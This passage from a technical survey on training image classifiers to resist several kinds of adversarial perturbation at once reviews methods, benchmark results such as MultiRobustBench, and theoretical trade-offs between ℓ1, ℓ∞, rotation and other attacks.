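E-AT needs so little computation that developers can apply it to large networks that already resist attacks in one norm. Croce and Hein applied it to a WideResNet-70-16 that had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks with extra images. Before E-AT, the network's accuracy was 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. Three epochs of E-AT lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points to 54.3% and raised its ℓ1 accuracy to 58.3%. Afterwards, its ℓ2 accuracy was 78.2% and its union accuracy was 51.2%, the highest reported for these budgets at the time.

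Extra training images seem to help with mixtures, as they do with a single norm. After the same fine-tuning, a WideResNet-28-10 with extra images reached a union accuracy of 50.1%, while a larger WideResNet-34-20 without them reached 46.2%.

On ImageNet, a single epoch of training raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7%, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 41.7% to 36.4%. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier ImageNet results for several norms.

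Developers can use the same approach to add a perturbation type they learn about after training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with an ℓ∞-trained network and added StAdv, an attack that distorts an image by moving its pixels slightly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and training time relative to ordinary ℓ∞ training.

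| Training | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.4 | 14.9 | 11.9–14.9 | 1.0 |
| "Avg", from scratch | 30.1 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 3.1 |
| "Max", from scratch | 45.0 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on StAdv only, 10 epochs | 31.1 | 55.9 | 29.0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "max", 10 epochs | 44.1 | 57.4 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning with error-based sampling, 10 epochs | 44.8 | 54.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 |

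The published figures do not include the exact union accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network, but it must lie in the range shown. Fine-tuning the network on StAdv alone made it resist StAdv well but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 20 points. Keeping the ℓ∞ attack in the mixture prevented most of this loss. Ten epochs of "max" fine-tuning matched the results of "max" training from scratch in about a sixth of the time, not counting the original ℓ∞ training.

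"Avg" did badly here, although it had nearly matched "max" in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. The network trained with it did well against StAdv but poorly against ℓ∞ attacks, an imbalance that an average can hide.

Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores h(x):

average of max ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂

They prove that the gap between the loss under two attacks and the clean loss is at most a constant plus a multiple of the sum of these distances over both attacks. In their experiments, models trained with the penalty lost less of their resistance to the original attack during fine-tuning.

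### The best results so far

Union accuracies from different papers often can't be compared, because the papers use different attack budgets and sometimes different definitions. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. By that definition, the E-AT network in the ResNet-18 comparison would score 54.7%, even though its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone is 43.0%.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on equal terms, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack in each norm. The table gives union accuracy in per cent for two sets of budgets. The 2019 recipe is one of Tramèr and Boneh's two recipes.

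| Training | ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5, ℓ1 12 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5, ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4 | 25.5 |
| 2019 recipe | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 59.9 | 37.5 |

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) encourages the network to give similar scores to an image under attacks in different norms. S2O adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. Jin and colleagues claim that combining the two methods gives the best union accuracy to date at both sets of budgets. RAMP accounts for most of the improvement over the older methods. S2O adds only 0.8 and 0.4 points, which could be chance, because when Croce and Hein repeated their fine-tuning five times, the standard deviation of union accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.8 points, depending on the method.

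The budgets affect union accuracy more than the choice of method does. RAMP's union accuracy differs by 22 points between the two columns, while the methods within a column differ by at most 12. These figures therefore cannot be compared with the 51.2% from 2021, which was obtained with different budgets and a much larger network.

E-AT does poorly at the larger budgets because its geometric rule covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.61, far below the 1.5 in the test. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 25.5%, compared with 37.2% for RAMP. Croce and Hein recommend leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training only when the rule covers the whole ℓ2 budget. At the smaller budgets, the rule covers changes up to 0.31, short of the required 0.5, but E-AT still resisted ℓ2 changes about as well as the 2019 recipe. The rule is therefore conservative for neural networks, and it matters when the shortfall is large.

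All of these methods look for one set of weights that resists every norm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use different weights for different inputs. They first train one network on ℓ1 changes and another on ℓ∞ changes, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and connect them by a curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · ω + t² · θ₂

The formula gives the ℓ1-trained network at t = 0 and the ℓ∞-trained network at t = 1. Zhang and Wang keep these two networks fixed and train only ω, using MSD attacks on networks at random points along the curve. Resistance to ℓ1 attacks is highest near the ℓ1-trained end, resistance to ℓ∞ attacks is highest near the ℓ∞-trained end, and resistance to ℓ2 attacks is highest in between.

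Zhang and Wang then combine several of these networks into one. Most layers of the combined network use the same weights for every input. In the layers that matter most for robustness, a small component called a router picks one version of the weights for each input. An attacker could alter the image so that the router picks a version that is weak against that change. They therefore exclude points on the curve where robustness to any one norm is too low.

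They report union accuracies higher than the best competing method's by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their comparison includes MSD but not RAMP. The router's choice is also all-or-nothing, which gives gradient-based attacks little guidance, so gains of this size are convincing only if they persist under attacks aimed at the router.

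## Why resistance to one kind of change can cost resistance to another

Networks trained on several kinds of change usually resist each one less well than a network trained on that kind alone. Better training might close the gap, but Tramèr and Boneh constructed an artificial task whose data make this impossible for any classifier. They call two kinds of change mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower error than random guessing, averaged over the two attacks.

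### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature, x₁ to x_d, equals yη plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p₀ = 0.95, one weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, because its average of ±0.03 is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. The sum of all 10,000 weak features has an average of ±300 and a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

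The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, and the ℓ1 attacker can make changes that total up to 2. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two simple classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 | 99.86 |
| Sign of x₀ | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum by 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, which turns an average of +300 into −300. The ℓ1 attacker can shift it by only 2. However, the ℓ1 attacker can move x₀ from +1 to −1 by using its whole budget there, while the ℓ∞ attacker can change x₀ by only 0.06, which is too little to flip its sign.

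Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the norm. Reversing all the weak features takes a change of size 0.06 in ℓ∞, 6 in ℓ2 and 600 in ℓ1, while reversing x₀ takes a change of size 2 in all three.

### Why no classifier resists both attacks

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules out any such solution: with budgets of 2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks. The proof goes as follows:

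1. On inputs of class +1, the ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature. The weak features now look exactly like those of class −1, while x₀ still looks like class +1.
2. On inputs of class −1, the ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀. Now x₀ looks like class +1, while the weak features still look like class −1.
3. The two attacks have produced the same distribution of inputs from different classes. If a classifier answers +1 on a share q of these inputs, it is right on a share q of the ℓ∞-attacked ones and 1 − q of the ℓ1-attacked ones.
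4. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 1, and so do its errors.

Other attacks within the same budgets may do more harm, so the worst-case errors add up to at least 1. Their average is therefore at least 1/2, and union accuracy cannot exceed 50%. A classifier that always answers +1 does as well as these limits allow.

In the table, the accuracies of the x₀ classifier add up to 95% instead of 100% because a sensible attacker reverses x₀ only on inputs where it is right. Reversing it on the other 5% would correct the classifier's mistakes.

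The proof holds for any classifier, however it was trained, so a larger network, more training examples or a stronger training attack would not help on these data.

### Rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 covers ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. It assumes that the features lie on a grid and that the strong feature, x₀, varies a little around y. The weak features all have the same distribution, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging them and has to move x₀ to one of N positions. One of those positions usually holds a weak feature whose random value resembles x₀ for the opposite class. The attacker swaps the two, and x₀ then looks like another noisy weak feature.

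The average error is then at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. With at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d, one classifier has an error of at most 8% under ℓ∞ attacks, and another has an error of at most 5% under shifts and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attack types.

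An attacker can exchange two chosen features more freely in this model than with a real rotation, which moves all the pixels together.

### How much depends on the budgets

Theorem 1 applies only when the ℓ∞ budget is large enough to reverse the weak features completely. If the budget in the example were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the attacker could lower the average sum of the weak features only from 300 to 150. The classifier that uses this sum would then be right 93.3% of the time under ℓ∞ attacks and 99.86% under ℓ1 attacks, so the conflict would almost disappear.

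Tramèr and Boneh give an intermediate case, with at least 200 weak features, η = 2/√d, p₀ of about 0.977, and budgets of 1.5η in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ1. Their classifier takes the sign of

3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d)

For class +1, the first term is usually 3, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the second term by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse x₀ to lower the first term by 6, but pushing x₀ further gains nothing, and the rest of the budget barely affects the weak features. Either attack leaves an average score of about 1, and the union accuracy is at least 65%. The trade-off remains, but resisting both types one at a time is no longer impossible.

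### Do real images have this conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real images and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial patterns that behave somewhat like the weak features. On CIFAR-10, their mixed network's union accuracy was only about five points below the upper bound set by the separately trained networks, far from the total conflict in Theorem 1.

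A conflict like the one in the proof arises only if the attackers can turn two images of different classes into the same image. At Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 limits (4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1), two such images would differ by less than 5/255 per value on average, which is rare for photographs of different objects.

For a single perturbation type, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes. In four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, these distances were three to seven times the usual attack budget, except for a handful of very noisy examples. If two images are more than twice the budget apart, perturbations within the budget cannot make them the same.

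So a classifier that resists both types on nearly all these images probably exists, but the available data may not be enough to learn it. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. This fits the mixed networks' perfect accuracy on their training images, which suggested that the networks had memorised them.

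Other work also finds room for improvement. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes limits on how well any classifier could do against an attacker, based on which examples of different classes the attacker can make identical. Current robust classifiers fall far short of those limits. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when each class is concentrated in a small part of the input space, but the proof gives no general method for building them.

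This evidence suggests that the gap on CIFAR-10 is more likely to come from a shortage of data or a weakness in the training method than from an outright contradiction between the two kinds of robustness. It doesn't prove that the gap would close with enough data.

### Other theoretical trade-offs

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argued before Tramèr and Boneh that, in general, no single decision boundary is optimally robust in every norm. Its main example has two classes that lie on concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3 in 10,000 dimensions, the best boundary for ℓ2 is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The boundary that is everywhere equally far from both classes in ℓ∞ comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in ℓ2, so a tiny ℓ2 change can move some points on that sphere across it.

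But this conflict arises only if the boundary must have the widest possible margin at every point. The sphere of radius 2 also resists every ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.01, and no boundary could resist a larger ℓ∞ budget everywhere, because the classes come within 0.02 of each other in ℓ∞ distance. If the attacker has a fixed budget in each norm, the sphere therefore does as well as any boundary against both kinds of change.

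Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations instead of the worst rotation for each image. In their artificial data, x₀ stays in place, and a rotation moves the weak features. They prove that a classifier with accuracy s on randomly rotated inputs can have an accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of at most

1 − s(1 − p)/p

where p is the probability that x₀ equals the label. If p is 0.6, a classifier that is 97% accurate on rotated inputs can reach at most 35% under ℓ∞ attacks. If p is 0.95, the limit is about 95%, and a classifier that uses x₀ alone already reaches 95% in both tests. The theorem therefore implies a serious conflict only when the strong feature is unreliable.

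In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, training on larger random rotations steadily lowered robustness to ℓ∞ changes, and training on larger ℓ∞ changes steadily lowered robustness to rotations. Training on one and then the other did not help, because the network lost much of what it had learned first. The researchers got a better balance by applying ℓ∞ attacks to randomly transformed images and gradually making both the attacks and the transformations harder. Since a different training schedule improved the result, at least part of the measured trade-off came from the training method.

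*TaFD* (2026) proves a theorem about colour changes, treating the classifier's score near an image as linear with gradient g. Resistance to pixel changes requires g to be small, but the score must still rise by some amount C along a direction u to keep a sufficient margin. Resistance to colour changes also requires g to be at right angles to every direction in which the colours can change.

Suppose u = (3, 4), C = 1, and a colour change moves the input along the first axis. The shortest gradient with g · u = 1 is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. If the classifier must ignore colour, the gradient's first entry must be zero, and the shortest choice is (0, 0.25). This gradient is 25% longer, so the ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier is 20% smaller. If u had no colour component, ignoring colour would not reduce ℓ2 resistance. The size of the conflict depends on how much the classifier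 needs colour to tell the classes apart.

### Conflicts that run in one direction

Under Theorem 1, a classifier with high accuracy under either attack must have low accuracy under the other. On real images, the tradeoff can depend on the attack, even among attacks that move pixels. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), networks that were more resistant to PGD's pixel noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 tended to be less resistant to rotations and shifts. But their resistance to attacks that bend the image locally, by moving pixels along a smooth flow, rose steadily with their resistance to PGD.

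*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training on each attack changes a CIFAR-10 network's resistance to others. Semantic attacks alter visible properties of the image instead of adding small pixel noise. Training on norm-limited changes improved resistance to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to norm-limited changes. Some of this asymmetry may arise because the starting network was already ℓ∞-robust and so had more of that robustness to lose.

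There is also evidence that a classifier can sometimes recognise which type of attack it faces. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes PROTECTOR, which first identifies the perturbation type and then passes the image to a network trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it outperformed earlier defences by more than 5% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This approach could not work on Tramèr and Boneh's data, where the two attacks produce identical inputs from opposite classes. If PROTECTOR's advantage holds up against attacks designed to fool both stages, classifiers can resist several perturbation types better on real images than Theorem 1 allows.

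One trade-off is unavoidable once the budget is too large. An attacker can change an image enough to change its correct label, while a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size still gives the old label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) finds such images even within budgets where mathematical proofs guarantee that the classifier's answer will not change, so for these images the guaranteed answer is wrong. A smaller budget reduces the problem, but the paper finds that training with even conservative budgets made networks ignore some changes that matter.

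## Attacks left out of the training mixture

Training on several perturbation types makes a network more resistant to each of them, but attackers can combine two of those types in one image or use one the network wasn't trained on.

### Combining two trained types

Tramèr and Boneh tested their "max"-trained networks against affine attacks, which split the budget between two perturbation types, with a share β for one and the rest for the other. The attacker can choose a different β for each image.

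The attack combining rotations with ℓ∞ noise applied random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels. It then ran an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of (1 − β)ε on each transformed image and kept the most harmful result. The attack combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise updated the two kinds of noise in turn. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly.

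| Dataset | Types in training and in the attack | One type per image (union) | Both types combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise, rotations and shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise, rotations and shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise, ℓ1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

All three networks had trained on both types of attack at full strength, but never on both in the same image. Combining ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by 21.2 percentage points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10. Combining attacks in the two norms lowered it by only 3.1.

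In a linear model, as in the two-pixel example, an attacker gains nothing by combining two norms instead of using the better one alone, because using a fraction of either norm's budget has exactly that fraction of the full effect (Tramèr and Boneh, Claim 3).

Rotations do not scale in this way. A small rotation may do as much harm as a large one, which leaves most of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 4 uses the artificial data from their proof about rotations, where the rotation budget N is the number of positions the attacker can move the strong feature to.

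Suppose N is 10 and the model's score for an image is 1.1. The full noise budget lowers the score by 1. Moving the strong feature to the neighbouring position also lowers it by 1, and no other position lowers it more. Either attack alone leaves the score at 0.1, so the answer doesn't change. But the move needs only two of the ten positions, the feature's own and the one next to it, so it uses a fifth of the rotation budget. The attacker can also use four fifths of the noise budget, which lowers the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and changes the answer.

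Tramèr and Boneh prove that such images exist for any linear classifier whose feature weights are all positive and largest for the strong feature, if N is greater than 2. The combined attack then has a strictly higher success rate than an attack that chooses one of the two types.

The CIFAR-10 networks followed the same pattern, although they are not linear. Tramèr and Boneh describe combinations of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise as no stronger than the union of the two attacks. This slightly overstates the result, because accuracy still fell by 3.1 percentage points.

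Combining norms can do much more harm to some non-linear models. In the artificial task where one classifier reached a union accuracy of at least 65%, the attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget on the weak features and a third of the ℓ1 budget on the strong one. This shifts the average of every weak feature to zero and sets the strong feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

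### Nine attack types in MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models on attacks that were mostly absent from their training. They used nine types:

- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to the pixels
- two attacks on the coefficients of the JPEG format, one with an ℓ∞ limit and one with an ℓ1 limit
- StAdv and elastic deformation, which both move pixels
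- ReColor, which replaces the colours in an image with others and changes neighbouring pixels in similar ways
- changes with a limit on LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception

Each type came in 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. The strongest attacks went well beyond the usual perturbation budgets. The ℓ2 budget, for example, went up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5.

CARBEN, an earlier benchmark by Hsiung and colleagues (2022), combines ℓ∞ noise with rotation and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and searches for the most harmful order in which to apply them. Dai and colleagues left such whole-image changes out of their ranking because they found them much weaker than StAdv and ReColor.

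Five of the 16 models were trained on a mixture of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. One of these used "avg", one "max" and one MSD. The other two used Madaan and colleagues' random choice of norm, plus a loss term that encourages similar outputs for clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. Of the remaining 11 models, ten were trained on a single type of change and one without adversarial examples. None of the 16 was trained on all nine types.

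For each attack, Dai and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on that attack, and multiplied by 100. The average score is the mean of these ratios, and the worst-case score is the smallest.

Suppose a model classifies 60% of images correctly under a weak attack and 2% under a strong one, while networks trained on those attacks reach 80% and 20%. The model's accuracy is then 75% of theirs under the weak attack and 10% under the strong one, so its average score is 42.5 and its worst-case score is 10. Kang and colleagues' UAR score instead divides the sum of the model's accuracies by the sum of the trained networks' accuracies. This would give 62, which shows little sign of the model's failure under the strong attack.

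The table shows the top three models in each ranking.

| Ranking | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with extra images | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | ℓ2 only, with a million generated images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | LPIPS, with a variation penalty | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | LPIPS | 71.58 | 3.04 |
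| Worst case | Penalties on random changes, no adversarial examples | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The model with the best average score kept about two thirds of the accuracy that training on each attack would have given. The model with the best worst-case score, 3.30, had about a thirtieth of the accuracy of networks trained on the attack that hurt it most. Its accuracy under that attack was therefore at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

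Training on the mixture had no clear advantage over training on a single norm. The model with the highest average score was trained on the mixture and extra images, and its training budgets covered 15 of the 180 attacks. The ℓ2-trained model in second place scored just over two points lower, although its training budgets covered only four. Without extra images, a model trained on the same mixture scored lower than the ℓ2-trained model. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data, but none of the five mixed models ranked in the top three by worst-case score.

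Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The highest average score against elastic deformation was 38.48, from an ℓ∞-trained model that also used generated images in training. Against StAdv it was 50.35, from the LPIPS-trained model without the penalty.

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks and found that adding a million generated images to the training data raised the average score for every kind of training they tried. The worst-case score rose for the mixture of three norms, stayed about the same for ℓ∞ and LPIPS training, and fell for ℓ2 training. More data has greatly improved accuracy under a single attack, but it does not reliably help against the most harmful omitted attack.

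Longer training had a similar effect. The average score generally rose, but the worst-case score fell. An untrained network guesses, so it is right about 10% of the time even under the strongest attack. In the single-norm runs, the worst-case score dropped quickly in the first 50 epochs as the network came to rely on features that some attack could change. In the mixed runs, most of the drop came in the first ten epochs.

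Leaving an attack out of training does not fully explain these failures. For LPIPS training, elastic deformation caused most of the decline in the worst-case score, but the scores followed much the same course when Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to the training.

The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, and to save time it uses just two of AutoAttack's four attacks for each norm, so the scores may be too high. The reference networks are also small, so a larger network can score better because it is more accurate, even if it doesn't resist a wider range of attacks.

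### Why training does not constrain the omitted attacks

Adversarial training searches for harmful inputs only inside its perturbation sets. Two networks that give the same outputs throughout those sets have the same training loss, even if only one of them resists the omitted attacks, so minimising the loss does not favour that network. Adding another attack type to the mixture enlarges the region that training checks, but resistance outside that region still depends on how well the network happens to generalise.

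Tramèr and colleagues' bound for ensemble training expressed this dependence as a distance between the training attacks and the future attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), give a bound that depends on the network instead. They write S for the set of perturbations used in training and T for the attacker's set, and assume that T contains everything in S and more. They split the network into a part h that computes image features and a part g that turns those features into scores.

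The variation of h is the average, over all images, of the largest distance between the features of any two inputs that the attacker can produce from the same image:

V(h, T) = average of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, where x₁ and x₂ are both in T(x)

If the attacker can turn one image into two versions with features (2, 1) and (5, 5), the variation for that image is at least 5.

Let L_S and L_T be the average losses under the worst change in each set. The bound is

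L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The proof takes the worst input in T and the worst input in S. Both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the variation. Their scores then differ by at most σ times as much, and their losses by at most ρσ times as much.

Developers cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function s, which limits how much the variation can grow between the two sets:

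V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

The function must increase with the variation and approach zero as the variation approaches zero. If such a function exists, a network with low variation on the training attack also has low variation on the unseen one, and the gap in loss is at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, S)).

For linear features and norm-limited changes, an expansion function provably exists and is linear, provided that the features do not respond far more strongly to some directions of change than to others. If training uses no attack, S contains only the original image, so the variation on S is zero for every network. Without further restrictions on the network, no expansion function then exists.

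They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured the variation of 315 saved ResNet-18 networks for each of two training attacks. For networks trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, a line with a slope of 1.72 covered the growth in variation when the budget doubled. Going from ℓ2 changes of 0.5 to a set that also included ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 required a slope of 16.12. A slope fitted to these networks may not hold for others, and nobody can measure the variation under an attack that has not been invented.

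The bound can also be very loose. One ℓ∞-trained network had a loss of 0.93 under its training attack and a variation of 4.90. The scores themselves served as features, so σ is 1, and ρ is √2 for cross-entropy. At twice the training budget, the estimated limit on the loss is

0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 ≈ 12.85

but the measured loss was only 2.44. For a similar network with a variation of 0.98, the estimate was 3.64 and the measured loss 1.76. The bound is looser when variation is high because it treats every change in the scores as harmful, including changes that make the true label more likely. Even if T and S are identical, so that the gap in loss is zero, the bound still allows a gap as large as ρσ times the variation.

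Measured variation can also make the estimated limit too low. For an ℓ2-trained network at a budget of 1, the estimated limit was 1.16 but the measured loss was 1.51, so the estimate was not a valid upper bound. The search used to measure variation probably missed the largest difference, as any attack can.

### Penalising variation

The bound suggests training the network to have low variation on the attacks that developers do know. Dai and colleagues call this variation regularisation. They minimise the average of

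max L(θ, x′, y) + λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

where all the altered inputs lie in S and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the penalty, PGD starts from two random points in S and moves them so as to increase the distance between their features.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks. The training attack was either ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5 or ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255. In the columns for the other attacks, the attacker could use either the named attack or the training attack on each image. The last column also includes ReColor.

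| Training | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The largest gain was against StAdv, where the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, although neither the attack used in training nor the penalty had moved any pixels. Union accuracy improved by similar amounts in three repeated runs, so the improvement is not a chance result from one network.

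The remaining weakness is still severe. The best union accuracy in the table is 12.6% on CIFAR-10, where a classifier that gave every image the same answer would get 10%. The penalty raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained network only from 2.4% to 3.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 25.7% to 31.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The penalty also lowers clean accuracy, by ten points for the ℓ∞-trained network in the table and by 13 for a WideResNet. Penalizing variation carries this risk because a network that gives the same output for every input has no variation. Training takes longer too, because each update needs a second multi-step search.

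### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) tried to cover many perturbation types with one large set. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, allows any change that keeps the image within a limited LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS distance measures how much the internal activations of a trained network, such as AlexNet, differ between the two images. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do.

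One of their attacks takes steps and projects the result back into the permitted set, as PGD does. Another, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for exceeding it. It looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − τ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance and τ is the strength of the penalty. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack balanced harm against size in a similar way. In the faster version used for training, τ increases while the steps become smaller. The search can therefore leave the permitted set early on, but faces growing pressure to return.

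Dai and colleagues tested this training with and without their variation penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for LPA. The union column covers the four attacks to its left, none of which the networks had trained on.

| LPIPS training budget | Variation penalty | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
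|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | None | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | λ = 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

With the larger training budget, perceptual training gave 64.5% accuracy under StAdv and a union accuracy of 27.8% without the penalty. These results are much better than those of norm-based training above, although the ℓ∞ attack here has a smaller budget than the 12/255 in the earlier table.

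The attacks were not entirely new to the network because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the LPIPS set contains a large part of the other sets in the test. Part of this success therefore comes from training on a larger set, rather than from generalising beyond it. The set also depends on the choice of AlexNet, so a change that people barely notice falls outside it if AlexNet's activations differ greatly.

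Perceptual training can also fail against changes within its training budget. The network trained with a budget of 1 correctly classified only 9.8% of images under LPA at half that budget. The fast attack used in training had missed many harmful changes that the full attack found. This is closer to what happened with one-step training than with PGD training, where a longer search lowered accuracy by only a few points.

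The variation penalty raised accuracy under LPA to 30.8%. With the smaller training budget, it raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and barely affected clean accuracy. That improvement depended heavily on the penalty's strength, λ, and union accuracy was only 3.7% at λ = 0.05. Perceptual training with the penalty still had a worst-case score of 3.30 in MultiRobustBench.

### Rejecting doubtful inputs

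A model could also decline to classify an image when its confidence is low. Stutz and colleagues (2020) combine this option with adversarial training. Dai and colleagues describe the aim of this method as extending the protection from ℓ∞ training to stronger attacks, including norm-limited changes with larger budgets. The model does not have to recognise a heavily altered object, as long as its confidence is low enough that it declines to classify the image.

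Ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee such low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network still gave its wrong answers high confidence. A rejection method must therefore also train the network for low confidence, and an attacker who knows about the threshold will search for wrong answers with confidence above it.

Rejection also changes what a robustness figure means. If a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, a model that rejects every image scores 100%, so researchers also have to report how many clean images the model rejects. For some uses, rejection is harmful. If an attacker makes a driverless car's classifier reject every image of a stop sign, the classifier still fails to recognise the sign.

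### Updating the model when a new attack appears
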